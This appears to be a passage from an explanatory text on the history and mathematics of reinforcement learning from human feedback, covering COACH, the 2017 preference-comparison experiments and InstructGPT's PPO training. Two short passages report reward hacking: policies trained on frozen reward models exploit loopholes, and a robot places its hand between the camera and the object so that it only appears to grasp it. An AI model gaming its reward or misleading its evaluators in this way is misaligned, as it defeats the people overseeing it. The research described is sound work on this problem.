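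The dog experiment only partly fits this. A dog that always takes the detour should get 0 for taking it again, but these trainers gave −18.3, probably because they were also comparing the dog with the ideal route. That would do less harm than it seems, because using the value of the best possible action only changes the baseline, which adds noise but leaves the average update unchanged.

### COACH: the person in place of the critic's output

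An actor-critic system already has a place for an advantage, because the actor learns from δ, the critic's estimate of it. If a person's feedback f is an advantage, it can go straight to the actor. This is COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans):

e ← λe + ∇ln π(a|s)

w ← w + αfe

These are the actor's rules from 1983 in a more general form, with f instead of δ. To allow for reaction time, COACH takes a and s from a few steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds on the TurtleBot. It doesn't learn a value function, so the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes it as a method in which the human replaces the critic.

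In COACH, the trainer replaces both parts of Barto's critic. The trainer decides what counts as good, as the fixed critic does, and estimates how an action compares with the learner's usual behavior, as the adaptive critic does. But COACH has no rewards to check the trainer's judgment against, so if the trainer wrongly thinks a detour is quicker, the learner takes the detour.

COACH handles the imagined trainer's feedback well. When the trainer is silent, f = 0 and the weights don't change. A weak press still strengthens the action, however many presses came before it. Because COACH samples actions from its policy, a robot that mostly stands still will occasionally try the charger and earn praise for it, unless its policy has already become nearly deterministic.

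The policy gradient theorem guarantees that COACH reaches a local optimum if the feedback is, on average, Q minus some baseline. To give exactly the advantage, a trainer would need to know the learner's action probabilities, which real trainers can only estimate by watching.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared the methods in their grid world with three kinds of simulated trainer, running each combination 99 times:

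| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Did poorly without eligibility traces, reasonably with them |
| Right or wrong for each step | Did poorly | Did slightly better than COACH | Did well |
| Advantage | 14% of runs still failing after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

Each method did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for. The TAMER column is weak evidence about TAMER itself, because this version added αf to its prediction at each step instead of moving the prediction toward f. Repeated praise therefore raised the prediction without limit.

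The eligibility traces explain how COACH can handle more than one kind of feedback. If the trace never fades, each action gets credit for all the feedback that follows it. When the feedback is a reward, this adds up to the return. When it is an advantage, the feedback on later actions averages zero, because a policy's own actions are on average as good as the policy, and only the action's own advantage remains. Shah and colleagues use this to prove that a variant called E-COACH converges with rewards, right-or-wrong labels and advantages, though possibly to a local optimum. They had to add discounting because the original COACH behaves as if γ were 1. In one of their examples, it chooses a total of 14 spread over several steps when a trainer with γ below 0.6 would prefer an immediate 10.

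On the TurtleBot, COACH learned five behaviors in under two minutes each. For one of them, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave a large reward with a very long trace, so that the whole approach got credit. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviors but failed at this one and at moving back and forth between the two objects. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how COACH worked, so an ordinary user might get worse results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learning from raw pixels in Minecraft.

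All of these systems need a person to watch while the program acts. Deep TAMER's trainers gave roughly 1,000 signals in 15 minutes, while the game ran at about 20 steps a second. At that speed, watching the 50 million steps that an Atari program often needs would take 29 days without a break.

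## The 2017 human preferences experiment: a reward function learned from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI, another AI laboratory, trained a network to predict people's judgments and used its predictions as the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. A person can't watch all 50 million steps of a training run, but the network can score every one. For an Atari game, people spent about five hours comparing pairs of short video clips. Each clip lasted 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons covered at most 275,000 steps, or about half a percent of the training run.

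### Three processes at once

The system has a policy π and a reward model r̂, which are separate deep networks. Three processes run in parallel:

1. The policy acts in a game or a simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to earn as much predicted reward r̂ as possible.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from this behavior and sends them to a person, who chooses the better one.
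3. Supervised learning fits r̂ to the comparisons collected so far.

Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer. They could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The program discarded the pairs that people couldn't judge.

Contractors who didn't know how the algorithm worked made most of the comparisons. For Atari, they first played the game themselves for five minutes. Their instructions were to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the program had got into its situation. The researchers also specified what counted as better. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the first priority was moving to the right, and contractors used height only to break ties. On these tasks, then, the contractors were applying a goal that the researchers had set.

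Christiano and colleagues removed other clues to the goal. They covered the score on the Atari screen with a black box, since a reward model could have learned to read the score. They also changed some robot tasks in which an episode usually ends when the robot falls over, because ending early reveals that falling is important. In their versions, the episode continued after a fall.

### Turning choices into rewards

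A comparison only shows which of two clips a person prefers, but the policy needs a reward at every step. Christiano and colleagues connected the two with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to estimate scores from paired comparisons. Let R₁ be the sum of r̂ over all the steps of the first clip, and R₂ the sum over the second. The model predicts that a person will prefer the first clip with probability

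P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

and the second with probability P₂ = 1 − P₁. Elo ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings determining the probability that one beats the other. Training adjusts r̂ to reduce

loss = −Σ (μ₁ ln P₁ + μ₂ ln P₂)

where the sum runs over the comparisons. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they chose the second, it is the other way round, and for a tie both are 0.5.

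Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2.0 for the first clip and 1.0 for the second. Then P₁ = e²/(e² + e) = 0.731. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708. The loss is −ln 0.708, or about 0.35, if the person chooses the first clip, and −ln 0.292, or about 1.23, if they choose the second.

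The 10% allowance matters most when the totals are far apart. With a difference of 10, the plain formula gives the worse clip a probability of about 0.00005 of being chosen, so a person who clicks on it by accident produces a loss of 10. Training would then distort r̂ considerably to fit one mistaken click. With the allowance, the worse clip always has a probability of at least 0.05, and the loss can't exceed 3.

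If both totals rise by 5, to 7.0 and 6.0, the probability is still 0.731. The comparisons therefore provide information only about differences in reward, so a predicted reward of zero from r̂ doesn't mark a boundary between good and bad behavior. The program shifts the outputs to average zero and rescales them to a fixed spread.

This shift would matter if the policy could end an episode early, because adding 1 to the reward at every step favors longer episodes. In the same way, the grid world trainer's praise for every correct step taught Q-learning to avoid the goal. If the policy can't end episodes early, the shift adds the same amount to every policy's return and doesn't affect which policy is best.

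The formula also determines how a judgment of a whole clip affects single steps. Suppose P₁ is 0.731 and the person chooses the first clip. Without the 10% allowance, the loss pushes r̂ up at every step of that clip and down at every step of the other, all by the same amount, which is proportional to 1 − 0.731, or 0.269. Many of these steps had nothing to do with the choice. But over many comparisons, irrelevant details should appear about as often in rejected clips as in preferred ones, so their effects largely cancel out.

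Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over numerical ratings because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent ratings. They also tested both methods with a simulated judge, which either compared clips by their total true reward or reported that total for each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much that the totals are hard to predict. On Atari, neither method was consistently better.

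Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length.

### Choosing which clips to compare

A few thousand comparisons is a small training set for a deep network, so r̂ is the average of three networks, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons. Their predictions are more likely to differ on clips unlike those that people have judged. The program draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and sends people the pairs on which the predictions differ most.

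Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that it brought no improvement and slowed reward model training, so they went back to random pairs.

### The critic stays

Christiano and colleagues could train the policy with existing algorithms because r̂ provided the rewards. On Atari they used advantage actor-critic, a version of A3C that updates all its copies of the game together. They estimated the advantage as in A3C, but used predicted rewards instead of the game's. The settings were standard, including a discount factor of 0.99. On the robot tasks they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The only TRPO setting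 they adjusted was the bonus for random behavior, because the policy has to keep exploring while the reward changes.

In Barto's terms, the reward model replaces the fixed critic, and the adaptive critic stays. Learning the correct values is somewhat harder than in an ordinary Atari game, because each new batch of comparisons can change r̂, and therefore the correct values, even if the policy stays the same. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods because these methods work well when rewards change.

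Keeping the critic also makes the person's job easier. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break colored blocks. If a clip ends just after a well-aimed bounce, the contractor doesn't have to work out that the ball will hit a block two seconds later. r̂ learns to reward breaking blocks from other clips that show it, and the critic learns which bounces lead to it. In TAMER, which acts on its predictions of feedback without adding them up over time, the trainer has to look ahead.

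A learned reward also works outside actor-critic training. Ibarz and colleagues used a version of DQN, which learns Q-values but has no separate actor, and reported comparable success.

### What people judge in a clip

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip. They may instead be judging how good the decisions were.

Suppose the can-collecting robot has a low battery, and each clip shows a single step. In one clip the robot searches and finds a can, for a reward of 1. In the other it goes to the charger, for a reward of 0. The formula predicts a probability of 0.731 that people will prefer the first clip. But someone who knows the battery is about to die will probably prefer the clip where the robot recharges.

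*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes a model based on regret, which measures how far behavior falls short of the best possible. Recharging is the best action here, so its regret is 0. Searching returns −1.7 when the best possible return is 2.7, so its regret is 4.4. Replacing the totals in the same formula with −4.4 and 0 gives a probability of 0.988 that recharging is preferred. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) reports that regret describes real human preferences better than total reward does.

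If people judge by regret, then r̂ approximates each action's advantage, measured against the best possible policy. The training algorithm adds up these advantages as if they were rewards. If the estimates are perfect, the best policy still has the highest sum, because the best action always has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one. But the critic then has almost nothing to predict for a policy that acts well, because people's judgments already account for later consequences. And since comparisons don't fix the zero point, r̂ could give the best action a positive number at every step, which would again reward the policy for delaying the end of a task.

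Christiano and colleagues reduced the problem, perhaps unintentionally, by telling contractors to judge only events they actually saw in the clip. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies this approach by trying to make people's judgments fit the assumed model. The two models also agree in one special case, when both clips begin in the same situation and run to the end of a task with no randomness, because there is then nothing left to look ahead to.

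### Results on robots and Atari games

In most tests, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had a reward function. They hid this true reward from the learner and used it to measure success. They compared learners trained on human comparisons, on comparisons by a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and on the true reward itself.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward, though the results were less stable. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the average was slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that r̂ had learned to reward behavior that usually comes before a high reward. If so, r̂ was partly predicting future reward, as a critic does. On most tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. They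 were clearly better on Ant, a four-legged robot, where people were instructed to make standing upright their first criterion, which turned out to help the robot learn.

The seven Atari games were harder:

| Game | What contractors had to look for | Result compared with training on the game's score |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Shooting enemy ships without getting shot | Equal or close with 3,300 simulated comparisons |
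| Pong | Getting the ball past the opponent | Equal or close with 3,300 simulated comparisons |
| Seaquest | Shooting fish and submarines, rescuing divers, keeping enough air | Close in the end with simulated comparisons, but slower |
| Q*bert | Changing the color of blocks without falling off | Close in the end with simulated comparisons; failed to beat the first level with human ones |
| Space Invaders | Shooting enemy ships without getting shot | Worse, though the policy improved a lot |
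| Breakout | Breaking blocks and keeping the ball in play | Worse, though the policy improved a lot |
| Enduro | Passing other cars | Better with human comparisons |

The policies trained on human comparisons used 5,500 of them per game. In most games they did about as well as policies trained on the same number of simulated comparisons, or slightly worse. Training on human comparisons failed in Q*bert, probably because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, a driver who moves at random hardly ever passes a car, so the score gives the learner little to learn from. The contractors tended to reward any progress toward passing, so the learner got useful feedback much earlier.

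Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, while the others are averages of five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. Reinforcement learning results can vary considerably between runs, so these single runs show that the method can work with real people but not how reliably. The advantages on Ant and Enduro are particularly uncertain as a result. On two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback because time was short.

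Ibarz and colleagues later had contractors compare clips from nine Atari games. The policies had first been trained to imitate an expert player. Human comparisons did about as well as simulated ones in most games, better in BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors seemed to be trying to help by favoring clips in which the program explored in a particular direction. The learned reward then caused the policy to get stuck in repetitive behavior, so the kind of help that worked in Enduro can also do harm.

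Comparisons also can't easily teach a policy behavior it never produces. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are rare and hard to reach, policies trained on preferences without first learning from expert demonstrations made no progress.

### The backflip

The method is most useful when nobody has a reward function. Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper, a simulated robot, to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the policy trained for about 70 hours of simulated time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips, which multiplied the speed of the backward roll by a mixture of height and other measurements. With this function, the robot also flipped, but much less elegantly.

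With 800 comparisons, a two-legged simulated robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, a car in the game Enduro learned to stay level with the other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background disrupted this behavior. In both cases the researchers gave all the feedback themselves and judged the behavior only from videos, so the results show what was learned but don't measure how well.

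The researchers estimated that a day of computing for one Atari run cost about $25 and five hours of comparisons at the US minimum wage cost about $36. Human feedback was now cheap enough relative to computing that using less of it would save little.

### Why old comparisons are not enough

In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout it, and the policies did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

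The early clips probably explain this. An untrained Pong player constantly misses the ball and rarely scores. The first comparisons therefore contain many lost points and few won ones, so r̂ learns that missing is bad but learns very little about scoring. A policy that returns every ball then avoids everything r̂ penalizes. If people were still comparing clips, they would soon see a rally beside a winning shot and choose the winning shot.

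Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) describe the general problem in *Learning through human feedback*. After the feedback stops, the policy keeps exploring, and the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations nobody has judged. Some of its estimates will be too high, and training draws the policy toward the situations it overrates.

People normally keep supplying comparisons during training, but at a decreasing rate. On Atari, they judge 500 pairs from an untrained policy, and the rate of new comparisons then falls to half its initial value after five million frames and a third after ten million. The reward model trains only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that it gives enough weight to recent behavior.

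Reusing a reward model can also fail, even if the model worked well the first time. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new policies from scratch. This was a tougher test than the one in Pong, because these models had learned from comparisons gathered over a whole run. The new policies did not do significantly better in any game than policies trained alongside their reward model. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, because they found loopholes in the reward model that raised the predicted reward dramatically while the true score collapsed.

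With continuing feedback, people could mark behavior that exploited a loophole as worse once it became common, and the reward model would adjust. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. An adaptive critic corrects its predictions using the new reward at every step, but the reward model can adjust only when a person gives more feedback.

New comparisons don't help when people can't see what is wrong. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only looked like it was grasping it. The people judging the clips preferred this, so further comparisons would have reinforced the mistake. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth, which solved the problem.

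### Where the method came from

Christiano and colleagues built on earlier work on learning from preferences. They write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and his co-authors, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows a third paper, by Aaron Wilson's group.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, were interested in swarms of robots, for which it is hard to write a reward because the goal concerns the swarm and not any single robot. Demonstrating the behavior is hard too. But a person can watch the swarm and decide whether it did better than before. Their program works in a loop:

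1. The robot carries out a policy from beginning to end.
2. The person compares this run with the best one so far.
3. The program describes each run by the share of time spent in different kinds of situation, and finds weights for these shares that agree with the person's rankings.
4. It searches for a new policy that is likely to improve on the best one, and starts again.

The program needed only about two dozen rankings to learn Mountain Car and a simulated cancer treatment. It already learned a score from comparisons and looked for behavior that scored well, but it had no critic. It evaluated whole policies directly, which would be impractical for a large network playing Atari.

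Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, also from 2012, replaced whole runs with short clips, usually of ten steps. Their program selects situations in which two plausible policies would behave differently, much as Christiano and colleagues later looked for disagreement among reward models. It tries to infer the person's target policy instead of a reward, assuming that the person prefers the clip closer to that policy. Their experiments used a simulated judge. Both clips had to start from the same situation, which requires a simulator that can be reset. Christiano and colleagues dropped this condition. Because one clip could then start from a better position than the other, they told contractors to ignore how the program had got there.

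*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) added a model of human error. It assumes that people make mistakes only when the difference in quality between two runs is below some unknown limit. The 10% allowance in the 2017 experiment instead covers mistakes that can happen however obvious the answer is.

Because the clips were short, Christiano and colleagues could collect roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as in Akrour's experiments, with less than ten times as much human work. They describe their main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning.

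TAMER is better described as an early relative of the 2017 method, and the work of Akrour and Wilson as the direct source of its reward model. Christiano and colleagues cite TAMER as a less similar algorithm. It learns from scores for recent actions, while theirs learns from choices between clips. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) also treats the two kinds of feedback as separate lines of research. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey, instead traces the origin of RLHF to Knox and Stone's TAMER. There is a case for this, since TAMER already used supervised learning to predict human feedback.

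Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the optimization methods of RLHF to control theory and reinforcement learning, and its treatment of preferences to economics, psychology and philosophy. In the 2017 system, the reward model comes from preference learning and uses a statistical formula from 1952, while the policy and critic come from the actor-critic research that began with the cart-pole problem.

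Lambert and colleagues also note that writing on RLHF rarely mentions inverse reinforcement learning, although the two are closely related. The 2017 paper, however, cites Ng and Russell and presents its method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

Their larger concern is that RLHF took its optimization methods from fields where success is clearly defined. A control engineer can usually check whether a machine has reached its target, but a model of human preferences has no built-in target. Christiano and colleagues could compare r̂ with the hidden true reward on the fifteen standard tasks, but for the backflip they could only watch the video and decide whether they liked it.

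## InstructGPT: a reward model and a critic in the same training run

In 2022, OpenAI used human comparisons of model outputs to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which is different from doing what someone asks. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

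*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of InstructGPT, which ran a policy, a reward model, a critic and a frozen reference model at once. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents this as the standard recipe when ChatGPT came out.

### From Atari clips to summaries

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In reinforcement learning terms, the situation is the prompt plus the response so far, and the action is the next token. The model is already a policy, because it gives a probability for every possible next token.

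Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the 2017 method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. In two of their tasks, people read a passage from a book with four possible continuations. They picked the most cheerful continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. After training on 5,000 of these choices, the model beat the original GPT-2 in 88% of comparisons for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

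Training worked less well for summaries. With 60,000 choices from labelers, the people paid to compare the texts, the model learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The labelers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, but slightly preferred the first three sentences of the post to either. Their instructions were to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that many labelers looked for copied text as a quick way to check accuracy. If so, the reward model learned the labelers' way of choosing, which was not what the researchers wanted it to learn.

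In these experiments, labelers kept judging new summaries while the policy trained, as in 2017. Labelers preferred the resulting policy's summaries about two thirds of the time over those of a policy whose reward model had learned only from the original GPT-2's summaries. But collecting labels during training made the software complicated, and Ziegler and colleagues often discovered bad labels too late. They therefore recommended collecting comparisons in batches, then fitting the reward model, freezing it, and training the policy before collecting the next batch.

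Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this for Reddit posts, with a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. They also worked much more closely with their labelers, who agreed with the researchers' choices 77% of the time. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

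Ziegler's policy and critic shared a network, as in A3C. Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks because early updates to the critic could damage the policy's ability to write. They found that the policy then reached higher rewards.

### Forty labelers and three datasets

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, choosing people who did well on a screening test. The training had three steps, each with its own set of prompts:

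1. For about 13,000 prompts, labelers wrote demonstrations of a good response. GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine responses from the models. The reward model learned to predict these rankings.
3. For about 31,000 prompts from customers, nobody wrote or judged anything. The policy wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning trained the policy to get higher scores.

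A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so people can supply comparisons faster by ranking responses. The reward model learned from these pairs with the formula of the 2017 experiment, except that it scored a whole response instead of every step. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the model overfitted because the same responses came up repeatedly. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt at once.

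The reward model agreed with labelers about as often as they agreed with one another, which was 73% of the time. In a test with several groups of labelers, reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by labelers whose comparisons were in their training data and 70% of those made by other labelers.

Most of the ranked responses came from models that had learned only from demonstrations. In step 3, the policy moves away from those models, but the reward model stays frozen. The researchers can repeat steps 2 and 3 with new rankings, but no one corrects the reward model's scores during a single run.

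### Four networks

| Network | Input | Output | Learns from | During step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Prompt and response so far | A probability for every possible next token | Demonstrations, then advantages | Changes |
| Reference model | Prompt and response so far | A probability for every possible next token | Demonstrations | Frozen |
| Reward model | Prompt and complete response | One score | Rankings | Frozen |
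| Critic | Prompt and response so far | The total reward still to come | Rewards that the policy earns | Changes |

In the largest version of InstructGPT, the policy and the reference model each had 175 billion parameters, while the reward model and the critic had 6 billion each. OpenAI also tried reward models with 175 billion parameters, but their training was less stable and they would have required much more compute in step 3. OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter networks with every size of policy, so the smallest policy, with 1.3 billion parameters, had a critic several times its size.

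The critic starts as a copy of the reward model, an idea from Stiennon and colleagues. This is a sensible starting point because the critic doesn't have to learn language from scratch, and because near the end of a response the reward still to come is close to the reward model's score. But it makes the two even easier to confuse, because they have the same architecture and, before the first update, the same weights, so they output the same number for any text.

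The reward model and the critic soon differ, because the critic has to predict the current policy's scores, which change as the policy learns. Suppose a policy has written the first few words of a response. Half the time it finishes well and scores 1.2, and half the time it finishes badly and scores 0. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the critic should output the average, 0.6, for those first words. Once the policy has learned to finish well every time, the critic should output 1.2. The reward model's score for a given response doesn't change. The reward model has also never learned to score unfinished responses, which make up nearly everything the critic reads.

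### A three-token response

Suppose someone asks for the capital of France and the policy writes "It is Paris", which counts as three tokens here. The reward model gives the whole response a score of 1.2.

The KL penalty compares the probability that the policy gave each token with the probability that the reference model gives it. The natural logarithm of the ratio, ln(π/π_ref), is 0.5 for "It", −0.2 for "is" and 1.0 for "Paris". So the policy was about 1.65 times as likely as the reference model to write "It", 0.82 times as likely to write "is", and 2.7 times as likely to write "Paris". The researchers choose a number β, here 0.1, and subtract β times the log-ratio from the reward for each token. The score arrives only with the last token, so the three rewards are

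−0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05

−0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.02

1.2 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 1.10

The second token gets a small bonus because the policy was less likely to write it than the reference model was. Individual responses can gain from such bonuses, but the policy can't gain on average, because the log-ratio averaged over everything the policy writes is its KL divergence from the reference model, which is never negative.

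The critic also predicted the return before each token, giving 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. Rewards are not discounted, so the return for each token is the sum of the rewards from that token on. The advantage is that return minus the critic's prediction.

| | "It" | "is" | "Paris" | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.0 | Policy and reference model |
| Score | | | 1.2 | Reward model |
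| Reward | −0.05 | 0.02 | 1.10 | Score minus β × log-ratio |
| Return | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.10 | Sum of this reward and later ones |
| Value | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Critic |
| Advantage | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.40 | Return minus value |

All three advantages are positive, so training makes all three tokens more likely.

If the reward model had wrongly scored the response at 0.2, the advantages would be −0.73, −0.78 and −0.60. The policy would become less likely to give a correct answer, and the critic would learn to predict a low reward for it. If the critic had wrongly predicted 0 throughout, the advantages would be 1.07, 1.12 and 1.10. These are too large, but the critic is only a baseline here, so the average update would stay the same.

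### How far to trust the critic

In a long response, the full return is a noisy measure of any single token. The policy can instead learn from the temporal-difference error δ, as the actor did in 1983:

δ₁ = −0.05 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.05

δ₂ = 0.02 + 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.18

δ₃ = 1.10 − 0.7 = 0.40

The second number is now negative because the critic's prediction fell after the policy wrote "is". An actor that learned from δ alone would make "is" less likely, which would be a mistake if the lower prediction was wrong.

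Generalized advantage estimation lets researchers choose a point between the two. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, add up the later errors with shrinking weights:

A₁ = δ₁ + γλδ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ + …

With λ = 0, this is δ. With λ = 1, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel out, leaving the return minus the value, as in the table. Stiennon and colleagues used λ = 0.95 with no discounting, which would give 0.24, 0.20 and 0.40 here. λ has much the same effect as it did in the eligibility traces of the pole-balancing system, where it also set how far back an error reached.

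The choice between 0.95 and 1 hardly matters for three tokens, but Stiennon's summaries could be up to 48 tokens long. At the first token of a summary that long, the weight of the last error shrinks to 0.95⁴⁷, or about 9%. The policy therefore learns how to start a long summary mostly from changes in the critic's predictions along the way, and if the critic misjudges half-finished summaries, the policy can learn to start them badly. Schulman and colleagues consider this bias worse than noise, because more data doesn't remove it.

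### Clipping the updates

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, then uses the advantages to update the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for robots and Atari games. Generating responses takes a lot of computation, so it helps to update the policy several times with each batch. PPO addresses the problem this creates: after the first update, the batch no longer comes from the current policy, and further updates can make the policy much worse.

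PPO keeps track of how much the policy has changed since it wrote the batch. Let ρ be the current probability of a token divided by its probability at the time of writing. For each token, training increases

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where the clip function replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest limit. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2, so the limits were 0.8 and 1.2.

"Paris" has an advantage of 0.40. Suppose the policy gave it a probability of 0.5 when it generated the response. Raising this to 0.6 makes ρ equal to 1.2 and the formula equal to 0.48. Above 0.6 the formula stays at 0.48, so this token provides no incentive to raise its probability further until the next batch. For a token with a negative advantage, the formula stops changing once the token's probability has fallen by a fifth.

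Taking the minimum lets PPO correct the policy when it has moved the wrong way. If updates for other tokens push "Paris" down to 0.35, then ρ is 0.7. The clipped version would be constant at 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32, so it would give no gradient to raise the probability. The unclipped version is 0.28, which is lower, so PPO uses it and training raises the probability again.

On seven simulated robot tasks, where 0 was the score of a random policy and 1 the best result, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping or any other limit on the updates. For InstructGPT, OpenAI split each batch of 512 responses into eight parts and used each part for one update.

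Clipping keeps the policy close to the version that generated the current batch. An InstructGPT run has roughly 500 batches, so small changes could still add up to a large one. The KL penalty limits this drift by penalizing the policy for moving away from the reference model, which never changes.

PPO trains the critic too, by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the returns. The 2017 PPO paper labels the algorithm "Actor-Critic Style", and only the source of the reward had to change for language models. Lambert instead emphasizes the differences from ordinary reinforcement learning. A response doesn't affect which prompt comes next, and the whole response gets one score, so it can count as a single action. Ouyang and colleagues also describe their task this way. But their critic makes a prediction at every token, which only makes sense if each token is an action.

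### What the KL penalty aims for

For a whole response y to a prompt x, the total reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Ziegler and colleagues give two general reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from always writing the same thing, and it keeps it near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. They also state which policy earns the highest average R:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

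The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score. To see why, let Z be the sum of the right-hand side over all possible responses, so that dividing by Z gives probabilities that add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z

Putting this into R, the reference model cancels out, and the average reward of any policy π becomes

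β ln Z − β KL(π, π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is lowest, at zero, when π equals π*.

Under this formula, a small β makes the best policy strongly favor responses that people only slightly prefer. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their scores differ by 0.1. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people would choose the higher-scoring one only 52.5% of the time. With β = 0.1, the best policy produces that response e¹, or about 2.7, times as often as the other. With β = 0.02, the value for InstructGPT, the ratio is e⁵, or about 148.

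InstructGPT may have stopped training before its policy reached the best possible result. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler's policies were still well short of that point after two million responses, though longer training closed most of the gap. InstructGPT trained on only 256,000, so stopping early probably helped keep it close to the reference model. The penalty still mattered, since people rated the results best with its coefficient β around 0.01 to 0.02 and poorly with β at 0 or 2.

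Adding a constant to every score has no effect on π*, because it multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor. OpenAI shifted the scores so that the demonstrations had an average score of 0. This shift can't favor longer episodes, as a shift in the 2017 experiment's rewards could, because InstructGPT receives only one score per response.

### Comparisons with GPT-3

Labelers preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

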